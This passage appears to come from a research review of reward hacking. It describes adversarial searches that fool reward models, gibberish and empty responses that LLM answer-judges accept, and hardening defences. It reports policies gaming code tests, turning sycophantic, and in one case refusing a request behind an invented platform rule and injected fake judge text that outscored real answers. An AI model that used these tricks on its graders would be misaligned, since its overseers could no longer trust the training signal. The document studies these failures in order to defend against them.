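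Language-model judges gave less consistent results. The success rates were 99%, 71% and 76% with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, fairly close to the human figures. Llama 405B's judgments gave similar rates for two of the targets but only 24% for Llama-Nemotron 70B, which would make that reward model seem fairly sound. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool the judges too. Their scoring rule may also have lowered the figures, because it counted a judge's preference only if it stayed the same when the two responses were swapped.

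Reward models also fail in different ways on the same test pairs. *HARVE* (2026) compared eight open reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs made of a good response and a "hacked" one. The models scored the good response higher in 68 to 84% of pairs on average, but several did worse than chance on particular kinds of exploit. One was right on only 21% of the pairs that tested the removal of hedges. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of exploit.

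Adv-RM's attacks on one reward model seldom worked on another. There was some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. Adversarial images transfer far more readily between classifiers, but the search method probably causes part of this difference. The attacks on the other two models used Llama-Nemotron 70B as the second model, so the search favored responses that Llama-Nemotron 70B scored low. A response that fooled both models would have earned a poor reward and failed the filter. The weak transfer is therefore little evidence that reward models share few faults.

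### When disagreement says something about quality

Adv-RM works only if a large gap between two reward models is a sign of a bad response. Bukharin and colleagues checked this in the synthetic setup with two reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The correlation between the models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the initial policy and −0.70 on the responses that Adv-RM had found.

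A simple model accounts for the difference. Suppose each score is the true quality $q$ plus an independent error, so that $R_1=q+e_1$ and $R_2=q+e_2$. Then

$$R_1-R_2=e_1-e_2,$$

and quality has dropped out. On ordinary responses, a large gap means that at least one of the models has made a large error, but the response itself may be good or bad.

The search changes this by keeping only responses that the target scores well. If $R_1$ stays near some value $c$, then

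$$R_1-R_2\approx c-q-e_2,$$

and the gap grows as quality falls. It is now just the second model's score turned upside down. The correlation with quality is

$$-\frac{\mathrm{sd}(q)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e_2)}},$$

which comes to −0.71 if the second model's errors vary as much as quality does. So a correlation like the observed one doesn't require a very accurate second model. It does require responses that vary a lot in quality while the target's score hardly moves, and ordinary sampling produces few of those.

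Uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses an ensemble of reward models as a defence by subtracting a penalty for their disagreement from every response's reward. On ordinary responses, disagreement is almost unrelated to quality, and Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the penalty may mostly add noise to training. It becomes useful once the policy starts to write extreme responses. A search for counterexamples produces extreme responses from the start, so disagreement is a much more useful signal there.

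### Retraining on a thousand counterexamples

Each counterexample became the rejected response in a new training pair. The preferred response was an ordinary one to the same prompt, with an above-average score from the target. No human labelled these pairs, so the method relies on the attack's high success rate to make most of the labels correct. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* applies a similar method to models that check a solution step by step.

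Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, and they stopped. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. They suspect the reward model overfitted to the counterexamples because they were too alike.

The researchers repaired reward models with 8 billion parameters, not the three large targets. Policies trained against the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary ones. In the synthetic setup, the best gold score rose only slightly. Most of the benefit came from the score falling less after its peak, which matters to a developer who can't see the gold score and so doesn't know when to stop training.

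The repair raised the reward model's score on RewardBench, a static benchmark, only slightly, from 83.3 to 84.0, with a small loss on ordinary chat and small gains on harder chat and reasoning. A developer comparing the two models by benchmark score would have had almost no reason to prefer the repaired one.

The whole Adv-RM procedure took 672 hours on NVIDIA A100 chips, compared with 224 for conventional training, which takes 32 hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each of Adv-RM's two rounds adds another 224 hours because it trains a searching policy and a new reward model, so most of the extra time goes to the search. A method called RRM, which adds randomly chosen responses from other prompts to the training data, needs less computing and also did well, though training against Adv-RM's reward models was much more stable.

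Attacks stopped succeeding after two rounds, but this is limited evidence of robustness because the reward model had been trained to resist that same attack. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that the repaired models were never tested against standard attacks. They also find that a scoring model can appear more robust than it is if the attacker gets too few attempts. Similarly, Go programs retrained against earlier adversaries still lost to new ones.

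### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

A policy that starts from a pretrained model writes fluent text, as Adv-RM's mostly did. It would almost never produce pure gibberish, so reinforcement learning would have none to reward. Zhang and colleagues got around this by using the fact that different families of models have different vocabularies, the tables that match each token to a number. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, answer a prompt normally, then decoded its token numbers with the vocabulary of a reward model built on Llama 3.1, which turned a sensible answer into nonsense.

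The reward model scored this nonsense as a response to the original prompt, and GRPO used the score to update Qwen's original tokens. Apart from the reward, the policy's training was ordinary. In a second version, the policy and the reward model shared a vocabulary, and a single random shuffle of the table, fixed before training, garbled the text. The search used only the reward model's scores and needed neither a second model nor access to the reward model's weights.

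Zhang and colleagues trained the policies on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens and no KL penalty. They then tested the policies on 100 other prompts, with eight responses to each. Their two targets were the Llama-based and Qwen-based versions of Skywork-Reward-V2. The Llama-based version ranked first on RewardBench 2.

| Response | Average score, Llama-based reward model | Average score, Qwen-based reward model |
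|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Gibberish found using another model's vocabulary | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Gibberish found using a shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | +14.81 |

With the shuffled vocabulary, the Llama-based model scored all 800 responses above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. In the other three combinations of vocabulary and model, 93 to 98% of responses scored higher than GPT-5's. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 26.3 points gives odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

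A reward model has seen nothing like gibberish in training, so it could give high scores to anything strange. The random-token baseline is evidence against this. On the Llama-based model, even the best of eight random sequences averaged −2.33, and none outscored GPT-5. The reward model usually scores nonsense low, and the search found rare exceptions that a developer testing it on random tokens would have missed. Image classifiers are likewise fooled more easily by deliberate perturbations than by random noise.

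The patterns also took time to find. In the attack on the Llama-based model with Qwen's vocabulary, the average reward started at about −17 and rose slowly for about 500 steps, then steeply. The final responses were repetitive, but repetition alone did not produce the high score. The responses scored more than +30 at the full 2,048 tokens and about +7 when cut off at 1,792, while versions shorter than about 1,000 tokens had low or negative scores.

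### Whether ordinary training would get there

Both searches drop limits that apply to a policy in normal training. Adv-RM rewards its policy for a low score from the second model, and its stated reward has no KL penalty. TOMPA also has no KL penalty, and it garbles the policy's text before the reward model receives it, which a normal training pipeline would not do.

A weak KL penalty can't be relied on to keep a policy away from high-scoring gibberish if the policy ever finds it. Suppose the reference model gives each token of a 2,048-token string of gibberish a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that always writes this string has a KL divergence of about 14,000 nats from the reference model. With the coefficient of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is about 570 points, far more than the 26 points the gibberish gains over GPT-5's answers. With the 0.001 used for *DeepSeek-R1*,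 the penalty is only 14 points, so the gibberish still scores higher. Repetitive text would incur a smaller penalty, because after a few repeats a language model gives the next one a high probability.

A policy in ordinary training probably won't come across such inputs by chance. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested a small policy for 14 kinds of empty or bluffing answer that some judges accept as correct, and found that it naturally wrote one in only 19 of 174,760 responses. At that rate, a judge that accepted all of them would reward one in fewer than three of every hundred training steps. In the runs where a policy did learn to exploit a judge, the first pattern it exploited was already expected to earn reward in at least 1.9 responses per step at the start. Three runs from a policy that had not been fine-tuned on the patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps,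 even without a KL penalty. The gibberish that TOMPA found must be far rarer than bluffs in a normal policy's output, and a short burst of it would not even score well.

The overoptimised policies in the Adv-RM tests are more direct evidence, because they were optimised against the same reward models without any incentive to write badly. Bukharin and colleagues trained them for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. In the synthetic setup, 7.6% of their pairs on test prompts reversed the gold standard's ranking, and only 1.3% met the stricter definition, which Adv-RM met every time. Many of the overoptimised responses were good but had oddities such as too much formatting. Reversals were more common in the human comparisons, at about one pair in five, but those comparisons used the looser definition, which two responses of nearly equal quality can meet by chance.

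The usual reply to such evidence is that a stronger policy may later find any fault that exists. The overoptimised policies had 8 billion parameters and trained for 150 steps in the synthetic setup and 240 in the other, compared with 10,400 steps for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. A policy can also learn a trick from its training data instead of discovering it. When Lyu and colleagues put two of their patterns into the fine-tuning examples, at 1 to 2% each, the policy later exploited one of them in all six runs. They add that larger policies may find patterns outside the 14 kinds they looked for.

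The reply is fair, but it applies to every fault in every reward model and doesn't help in choosing which to fix first. A response without punctuation is only a few small steps from normal writing, and each step might raise the score a little, whereas two thousand tokens of multilingual fragments are much further away. Of the faults in these two studies, the ones Adv-RM found seem much more likely to appear in a real training run.

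Retraining the reward model on counterexamples from Adv-RM's adversarial search let normal training continue two to three times longer, which suggests that the search found some faults that normal training also encounters. But the counterexamples may have helped by teaching the reward model to give low scores to strange text of any kind. This explanation is plausible because RRM got good results using random responses and no search. Distinguishing the two explanations would require checking whether policies trained against the original reward model had begun to use the tricks that Adv-RM found.

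### Faults that both models share

Adv-RM cannot find a counterexample that fools both of its reward models. If both scores contain the same error $b$, then $b$ cancels in the difference $R_1-R_2$, just as quality does. With a weight of $\lambda=10$ on $R_2$, a worthless response that both models score at 3 earns $3-30=-27$, so training even drives the policy away from it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

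Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested Adv-RM on faults of this kind. One was sycophancy, here the tendency to give up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Another was gaming code tests, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, the rates were:

| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming of code tests |
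|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model, no KL penalty | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Ordinary reward model, KL penalty | 53.8% | 43.7% |
| Reward model repaired with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model repaired with Beigi's search | 43.1% | 32.3% |

Adv-RM reversed much of the increase in gaming but left the rate at more than nine times its original level. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remainder to biases that both reward models had learned from the same training data. Their own search uses no second reward model. It rewards a policy for scoring highly while evading a classifier that reads the target reward model's internal activations, and a KL penalty keeps the responses plausible as text. The counterexamples it found repaired the reward model somewhat better than Adv-RM's did, but Beigi and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and may have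 tuned their own method more carefully.

TOMPA needs no second model, so it can find errors that two models would share, but it only finds gibberish that the reward model overrates. It would miss sycophantic answers and gamed tests, which are fluent. Comparing two reward models may miss them too, because models trained on the same preferences may overrate them equally. An ordinary policy can also learn such behaviour easily. In Beigi's experiment, plain reinforcement learning on the reward model's score nearly doubled the rate of sycophancy, without any deliberate search for failures.

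## Judges that check answers to maths problems

A policy can exploit a judge even when the judge only has to compare the answer in the policy's response with a known reference answer. In July 2025, Zhao and colleagues described a training run in which the policy stopped giving answers and still earned reward.

Zhao and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the original model rose steeply. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. For 94% of them, it wrote only a stock phrase announcing its reasoning. Nearly all its other responses were openers of the same kind. The judge marked about 90% of them correct. The run had a KL penalty, but its coefficient of 0.01 was too small to prevent the collapse.

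### Ten responses with nothing in them

Zhao and colleagues tested how common the weakness was by giving ten existing judges ten responses that contained no answer. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, three were English phrases that open a solution, and three were the word for "solution" in other languages. Each judge also saw the question and the reference answer. The questions came from a multi-subject set, a set of open reasoning questions called NaturalReasoning, and three maths sets: GSM8K (primary-school arithmetic), MATH (harder school problems) and AIME (an American competition for strong students). The table gives the false positive rate for eight of the judges, averaged over the ten responses. Omni-Judge and general-verifier are models fine-tuned to check answers.

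| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66% | 77% | 83% | 88% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51% | 62% | 88% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9% | 15% | 13% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 20% | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 5% | 18% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 3% | 5% | 26% | 28% |
| Omni-Judge | 20% | 16% | 9% | 23% | 4% |
| general-verifier | 5% | 6% | 9% | 14% | 15% |

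On the multi-subject set, o1 and Claude 4 accepted almost none of these responses. A developer who tested only on that set might choose Claude 4 to grade competition maths, where it accepted more than a quarter of them. It accepted a blank space on 58% of the MATH problems. The model o1 was fooled most often on GSM8K, the easiest set. Averages over the ten responses also hide large differences. On AIME, general-verifier accepted one opening phrase 87% of the time and another 0.1%.

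Judges that agreed closely with people on ordinary responses still accepted contentless ones. Zhao and colleagues measured this agreement on 500 ordinary responses using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.88 and GPT-4o 0.90, but over the five sets Qwen2.5-72B accepted 67% of the contentless responses and GPT-4o 15%.

Banning a list of phrases would not fix this weakness. When Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases close in meaning to the English openers, they found one that fooled GPT-4o on half the GSM8K problems. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may be fooled at quite different rates.

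### Judges that solve the problem themselves

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 sometimes ignored its instruction to compare the response with the reference. Instead, it solved the problem itself, found that its solution matched the reference, and answered YES. They suspect that large judges tend to do this, which would explain why false positives in the Qwen2.5 family did not fall steadily as the models got larger. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest contentless responses, but it was a poor judge, with a kappa of only 0.10. False positives were much more common at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

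Removing the question from the prompt tests whether a judge's false positives come from solving the problem itself. This cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate from 88% to zero on GSM8K, from 79% to 3% on MATH and from 54% to zero on AIME. On NaturalReasoning the rate only fell from 62% to 50%, so the remaining errors must have another cause.

Zhao and colleagues also asked judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, and took a majority vote over five attempts. Each cell of this table gives the rate for a single direct verdict, then the rate for reasoning with a vote.

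| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88% → 96% | 79% → 81% | 54% → 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% → 88% | 22% → 52% | 4% → 4% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 83% → 97% | 88% → 83% | 89% → 57% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 79% → 78% | 86% → 43% | 82% → 8% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude only that these techniques are unreliable. But unlike the old rates, the new ones fall from the easiest problems to the hardest for every judge, as we would expect from self-solving. Given room to reason, Qwen2.5-7B can solve a primary-school problem, see that its result matches the reference, and approve the blank response. It can seldom do the same for a competition problem. Self-solving is a poor explanation of the LLaMA3 models' direct verdicts, though, because those models accepted more than 80% of contentless answers to AIME problems, most of which they surely couldn't solve.

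Voting helps only when most of the votes are right. If five votes are independent and each has a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a response, the majority accepts it about 6% of the time, but if each has a 90% chance, the majority accepts it 99% of the time. Different judges also supply fewer independent opinions than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth about two independent votes.

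### Twenty thousand first sentences

Removing the question works well for maths, but judges of general questions often need it to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Zhao and colleagues therefore retrained the judge. They started with a public set of 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a policy's response and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it NO.

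The first sentence of a solution usually only restates the task, so the label is almost always right and needs no checking. None of the ten test responses appeared among the new examples. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples and called them Master-RM.

The 7-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1% of the contentless responses on average, and no more than 2.9% for any one response on any one dataset. It agreed with people as well as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement came from the original data. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of the responses before any fine-tuning, while a judge that other researchers had trained on the 160,000 examples alone accepted 1.1%. Adding the truncated solutions removed most of the remaining false acceptances, including a worst case of 11.5%.

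Gupta and Joshi point out that Master-RM's test was static. The ten known responses it used almost never fooled the model, but the test did not show whether a policy would find others that do in thousands of attempts.

### The verdict as a gap between two numbers

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, replaced the hand-picked responses with a search, and they also trained policies against the judges. Their search relies on how a judge produces a one-word verdict. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the verdict depends on the gap between two of them:

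$$F=z_{\text{NO}}-z_{\text{YES}}=(w_{\text{NO}}-w_{\text{YES}})^\top h+b.$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state after it has read the prompt, $w_{\text{NO}}$ and $w_{\text{YES}}$ are fixed weights, and $b$ is a constant. A positive gap $F$ means NO. If the judge can only choose between the two words, its probability of YES is $1/(1+e^{F})$, which is 12% for a gap of 2 and 88% for a gap of −2. When the reward is 1 or 0, only the sign matters, so a response that moves the gap from 0.1 to −0.1 gets the same reward as a perfect proof.

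For each of 50 questions, the search collects the short pieces of text that the model under test is most likely to generate at the start of a response. It puts each candidate in the judge's prompt as the response, keeps those that make $F$ negative, and ranks them by how many questions they work on. It needs no gradients or starting list. A policy might plausibly write these candidates, because they are likely under a language model. Their perplexity was between 1 and 100, compared with at least a million for strings from a gradient-based search.

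### Replacing an answer and adding to one

When the found strings replaced the whole response, they fooled six general-purpose judges on more than 90% of questions in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. This figure counts every question on which at least one string in the pool works, and the pools are large. The median success rate of a single string was 30%. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the top-ranked string worked on 33% of questions, at least one of the top ten worked on 62%, and at least one of all 936 worked on 99.9%. Zhao's ten responses, measured in the same way, reached 68%. Individual strings from the search were therefore about as effective as those people had found by hand, and the search's advantage was that it found hundreds more.

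A policy in training is more likely to write a wrong solution than a bare string. Li and colleagues therefore also took a wrong answer, wrapped it in an ordinary closing sentence and appended one found string. The rates were much lower, although they still count a question as lost if any string works:

| Judge | Questions on which an appended string worked |
|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28% |
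| Qwen3-30B | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% |
| Master-RM | 0% |

The judges also differed in what fooled them. Many strings contained the special markers that separate speakers in a chat, or imitated headings from the judge's prompt. Li and colleagues discarded every string with either feature and repeated the replacement test with strings found on other model families. The rate for Omni-Judge dropped from 30% to 1%, so a program that cleans responses before judging would remove most of that weakness. The rate for Qwen3-30B only dropped from 98% to 95%. A response consisting only of a plain word of assent fooled it on 50 to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset, and a filter can't delete ordinary words without damaging correct solutions.

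### Ten training runs against each judge

Li and colleagues then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with Qwen3-30B as the judge, using GRPO on 500 MATH problems. Each run lasted 500 steps and produced 8,000 responses. The researchers repeated the run with ten random seeds, and did the same with a hardened version of the judge.

To make the judge harder to fool, they fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples, half with the correct verdict YES and half with NO. The NO examples included adversarial strings they had already found, both alone and inside plausible solutions, as well as realistic wrong answers. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge gave at least 200 false positives.

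| | Undefended judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: average false positives per run | 655 | 42 |
| MATH: median | 168 | 40 |
| MATH: collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GSM8K: average false positives per run | 665 | 27 |
| GSM8K: median | 86 | 17 |
| GSM8K: collapsed runs | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Under the undefended judge, 88% of the false positives were empty strings. In one run the policy wrote coherent solutions for about 150 steps, then shorter and shorter ones, and by step 170 it wrote nothing. Just before its outputs became empty, it produced a stretch of gibberish. The judge approved the gibberish and stated the reference answer as if the policy had given it, which looks like another case of self-solving.

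A few runs account for much of this. One GSM8K run had 5,629 false positives, 43% of the total over all twenty undefended runs, so the 88% mostly reflects the worst cases. The medians, which better represent a typical run, fell by about four fifths. The threshold for collapse is also low, at 2.5% of a run's responses.

Two of the ten policies trained on MATH against the hardened judge still ended up writing very short responses, even though the judge rarely rewarded them for it. The judge therefore can't be the only cause of shrinking responses, and the policy's tiny size or the training settings probably contributed. In three training runs against the undefended judge, a policy with 7 billion parameters solved more problems and produced 96 to 191 false positives per run, so none reached the threshold.

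A new search still found strings that fooled the hardened judge. Before the training runs, strings that Li and colleagues had kept out of the fine-tuning worked on 0.4% of questions. Another search, with a different random seed and two other models, produced 3,954 new strings, and on 10% of questions at least one of them worked. The policies had not found these strings in 500 steps.

The mix of training examples also mattered. For Omni-Judge, random sampling from the found strings left the rate on unfamiliar strings at 32%, no better than without a defence, because one kind of string dominated the sample. Giving nine kinds equal weight cut the rate to 10%. Li and colleagues could not confirm that this balance helps in training, because their small policy never discovered Omni-Judge's weakness.

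Another possible repair is to use a trusted checker on some steps. According to Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues tried this with their deliberately faulty arithmetic checker. Using the trusted checker on every tenth step rescued runs that would otherwise have stalled, but preventing collapse required it on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

### Rule-based checkers and the models that overrule them

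Checking answers with fixed rules would avoid most of these failures. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers for maths and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But the checkers rejected 22% of correct answers on the hardest dataset, and they rejected more correct answers as the model writing them got stronger, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to match by rule. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares a rule-based checker with 13 language models and finds that a strong model-based checker matters most in training when the answers are hard to verify.

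In a hybrid system built by Huang and colleagues, rules check every response, and a language model checks only those the rules reject. With an untrained model of 1.5 billion parameters in that role, the policy's average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3, and training took about a quarter longer.

The hybrid accepts a response if either its rules or its model accepts it. This recovers correct answers in unusual formats, but it does not stop responses with no content, because the model can still accept a lone bracket that the rules reject.

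Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to check answers, but the policy trained with it learned to fool it. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the model recognised, among those the rules had rejected, from 49% to 62%, and also improved its precision. At about step 450 of the policy's training, the reward jumped, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy's responses fell steeply by the end. The policy had learned to write a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish. Its best checkpoint scored 55.6, which was worse than the best one trained with the less accurate model. Hacking also occurred on a second maths dataset and on general science questions.

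To see whether a static test could have predicted this, Huang and colleagues gave a range of judges 13 kinds of contentless or misleading answer to 471 problems. These are the results for the three model-based judges whose training runs they describe:

| Judge | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Opening claims that the answer is right | In training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, 1.5B | 24% | 21% | 22% | No hacking |
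| Fine-tuned model, 1.5B | 30% | 11% | 35% | Hacked from about step 450 |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | No hacking |

The test correctly identified xVerify, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to check answers, as robust. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with xVerify as the judge, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. But the test showed little difference between the fine-tuned judge that failed and the judge without fine-tuning that held up. The judge that failed even scored better on gibberish, although the policy later used gibberish to fool it.

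Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the untrained judge, but luck may also explain the result. In the *AdvJudge-Zero* experiments, the same undefended judge collapsed with half of the random seeds, so one run without a collapse is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

They attribute xVerify's robustness partly to its giving a verdict directly. The other two judges write out their reasoning first, and misleading text in a response can steer that reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-72B also gave direct verdicts in Zhao's test and accepted most of the contentless responses. Master-RM, like xVerify, gives a direct verdict and was fine-tuned for the task. That combination may explain their robustness, although these few judges differ in many other ways.

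### A judge that passed one static test and failed in training

The judge general-verifier shows how much results can depend on the choice of test. It has 1.5 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Test of general-verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected (Huang and colleagues) | Recognised 86%, more than any other judge tested |
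| Zhao's ten contentless responses on MATH (Zhao and colleagues) | Accepted 14% on average, and 67% for a blank space |
| The same ten responses on MATH (Li and colleagues) | Accepted none |
| Strings found on other models (Li and colleagues) | At least one worked on 0 to 4% of questions, depending on the dataset |
| Text imitating the judge's own prompt, on MATH (Li and colleagues) | At least one version worked on 32% of questions |
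| GRPO training (Li and colleagues) | Collapse in all five runs |

In each training run, about half of the 8,000 responses were false positives, roughly six times the average for the undefended Qwen3-30B. The policy submitted solutions that stopped before reaching an answer. The judge then supplied the missing answer in its own reasoning and approved the solution.

The strings from other models could not have revealed this, because each was at most seven tokens long and the search had chosen them for changing the first word of a direct verdict. A half-finished solution instead gives the judge something to complete.

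Li's low figures may also be partly an artefact of a token limit. Zhao and colleagues got a 67% false positive rate with a blank space on MATH, while Li and colleagues got zero with the same input. Li's standard evaluation let a judge write only five tokens, too few for general-verifier to finish its reasoning and reach a verdict. If that limit applied here, the test would have missed most acceptances. The failure in training would then be less surprising than it seems, since Zhao's static test had already exposed the weakness.

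One static test therefore wrongly made general-verifier look safe, and another wrongly made Huang's untrained judge look as dangerous as the fine-tuned one.

### The same wrong answer to every question

Contentless responses are also the same for every question, which may help them take over. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied the effect of this in a model small enough that they could calculate everything exactly. A network with about 100,000 parameters learned 64 single-digit multiplications. The checker always accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem, so its false positive rate stayed constant as they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

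Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted responses were wrong. When the judge accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training cut this share to 2.5%, and the network reached 97% accuracy. When the judge accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share averaged 16% after training, and accuracy ended at 84%.

The cause is that all the problems train the same weights. Each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes the network more likely to write it everywhere, and each problem that rejects it makes it less likely. Under simplifying assumptions, the pressure on a wrong answer $h$ from this sharing is roughly proportional to

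$$p_h\,(u-\bar V),$$

where $p_h$ is the probability that the policy writes $h$, $u$ is the share of problems on which the checker accepts it, and $\bar V$ is the share of the policy's responses that currently pass. Suppose a judge accepts a blank response on 60% of questions. The pressure favours blank responses while the policy passes on 40% of its attempts, and turns against them if honest answers raise the pass rate above 60%. This may be one reason why the 7-billion-parameter policy in the *AdvJudge-Zero* experiments, which solved more problems, exploited its judge less than the smaller one.

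The evidence comes from a toy model. The ten runs with a fully shared wrong answer ended at an average of 16%, with a range of 2% to 56%. At three times the learning rate, the share of wrong answers among accepted responses rose in all ten runs. More sharing led to more hacking at every learning rate where training was stable. In a control where each problem had its own parameters, sharing made almost no difference.

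This suggests that someone repairing a judge should start with the wrong answers that the policy already gives to many different questions. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of the checker's errors led to final accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart.

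## Judges of open-ended writing and question answering

Unlike a maths problem, a request for a short story or for advice on changing one's habits has no known answer to compare a response with, so a judge must rely on its own assessment of quality. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small policies against such judges to test whether a judge that reasons before scoring does better than one that doesn't. As in Gao's experiment, they used a stronger model's scores as a proxy for true quality.

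### Small judges trained to imitate a large one

The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before answering. It scored responses to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of these scores to fine-tune judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score straight away. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold standard's written reasoning as well as its scores, a step called distillation. GRPO then rewarded them for scoring close to the gold standard:

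$$r(s,\hat s)=1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81},$$

where $s$ is the gold standard's score and $\hat s$ the judge's. A judge that was three points off still earned 0.89. The main benefit of this second stage was that the judges almost stopped producing malformed verdicts, which had made up 5 to 10% of their output.

Three small policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, were then trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Their reward was the judge's expected score, $\sum_x x\,p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability the judge gives to score $x$. A judge that puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 9 gives a reward of 8.4, so a policy's reward rises even if it only makes the judge slightly more confident in the higher score.

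Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most reached the judge's maximum score of 9 while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but no judge prevented the fall. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of four coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found a similar benefit from size on primary-school maths, where policies fooled the larger judge in a model family to a lesser degree.

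The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. Policies got nearly the maximum score from them, and the gold score rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters, the gold score still declined, though less than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

### A refusal with top marks

The sudden rise of the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge came from one trick, which Liu and colleagues found throughout the 100 responses they read. In one response, the policy was asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success and refused, citing supposed platform rules against writing essays. It then added a fake end-of-response line, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule banning exactly what the user had asked for. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b treated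 the invented rule as real and the refusal as correct, and it scored the response 9.

The null model's answer on AlpacaEval also worked by adding text that the judge treated as part of its own prompt. People had designed that answer, and it was unclear whether a policy could find anything similar in training, but the Llama policy did. It probably didn't have to learn the whole trick at once, because chat models already refuse some requests and explain why.

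Liu and colleagues had tried to prevent this. Policies in their preliminary runs had produced manipulative text, so the judge's prompt marked where the response began and ended, and told the judge to treat any response crafted to get a high score as very poor. After finding the trick, they changed the prompt's format, content and structure, wrote rules against this pattern, and put rules in the system message, which gpt-oss-120b has been trained to prioritize, but the judge still failed to detect the trick.

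The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts, which are mostly difficult programming and maths questions. These scores include the benchmark's correction for style:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
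| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained against a judge that compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained against a judge that scores one response | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

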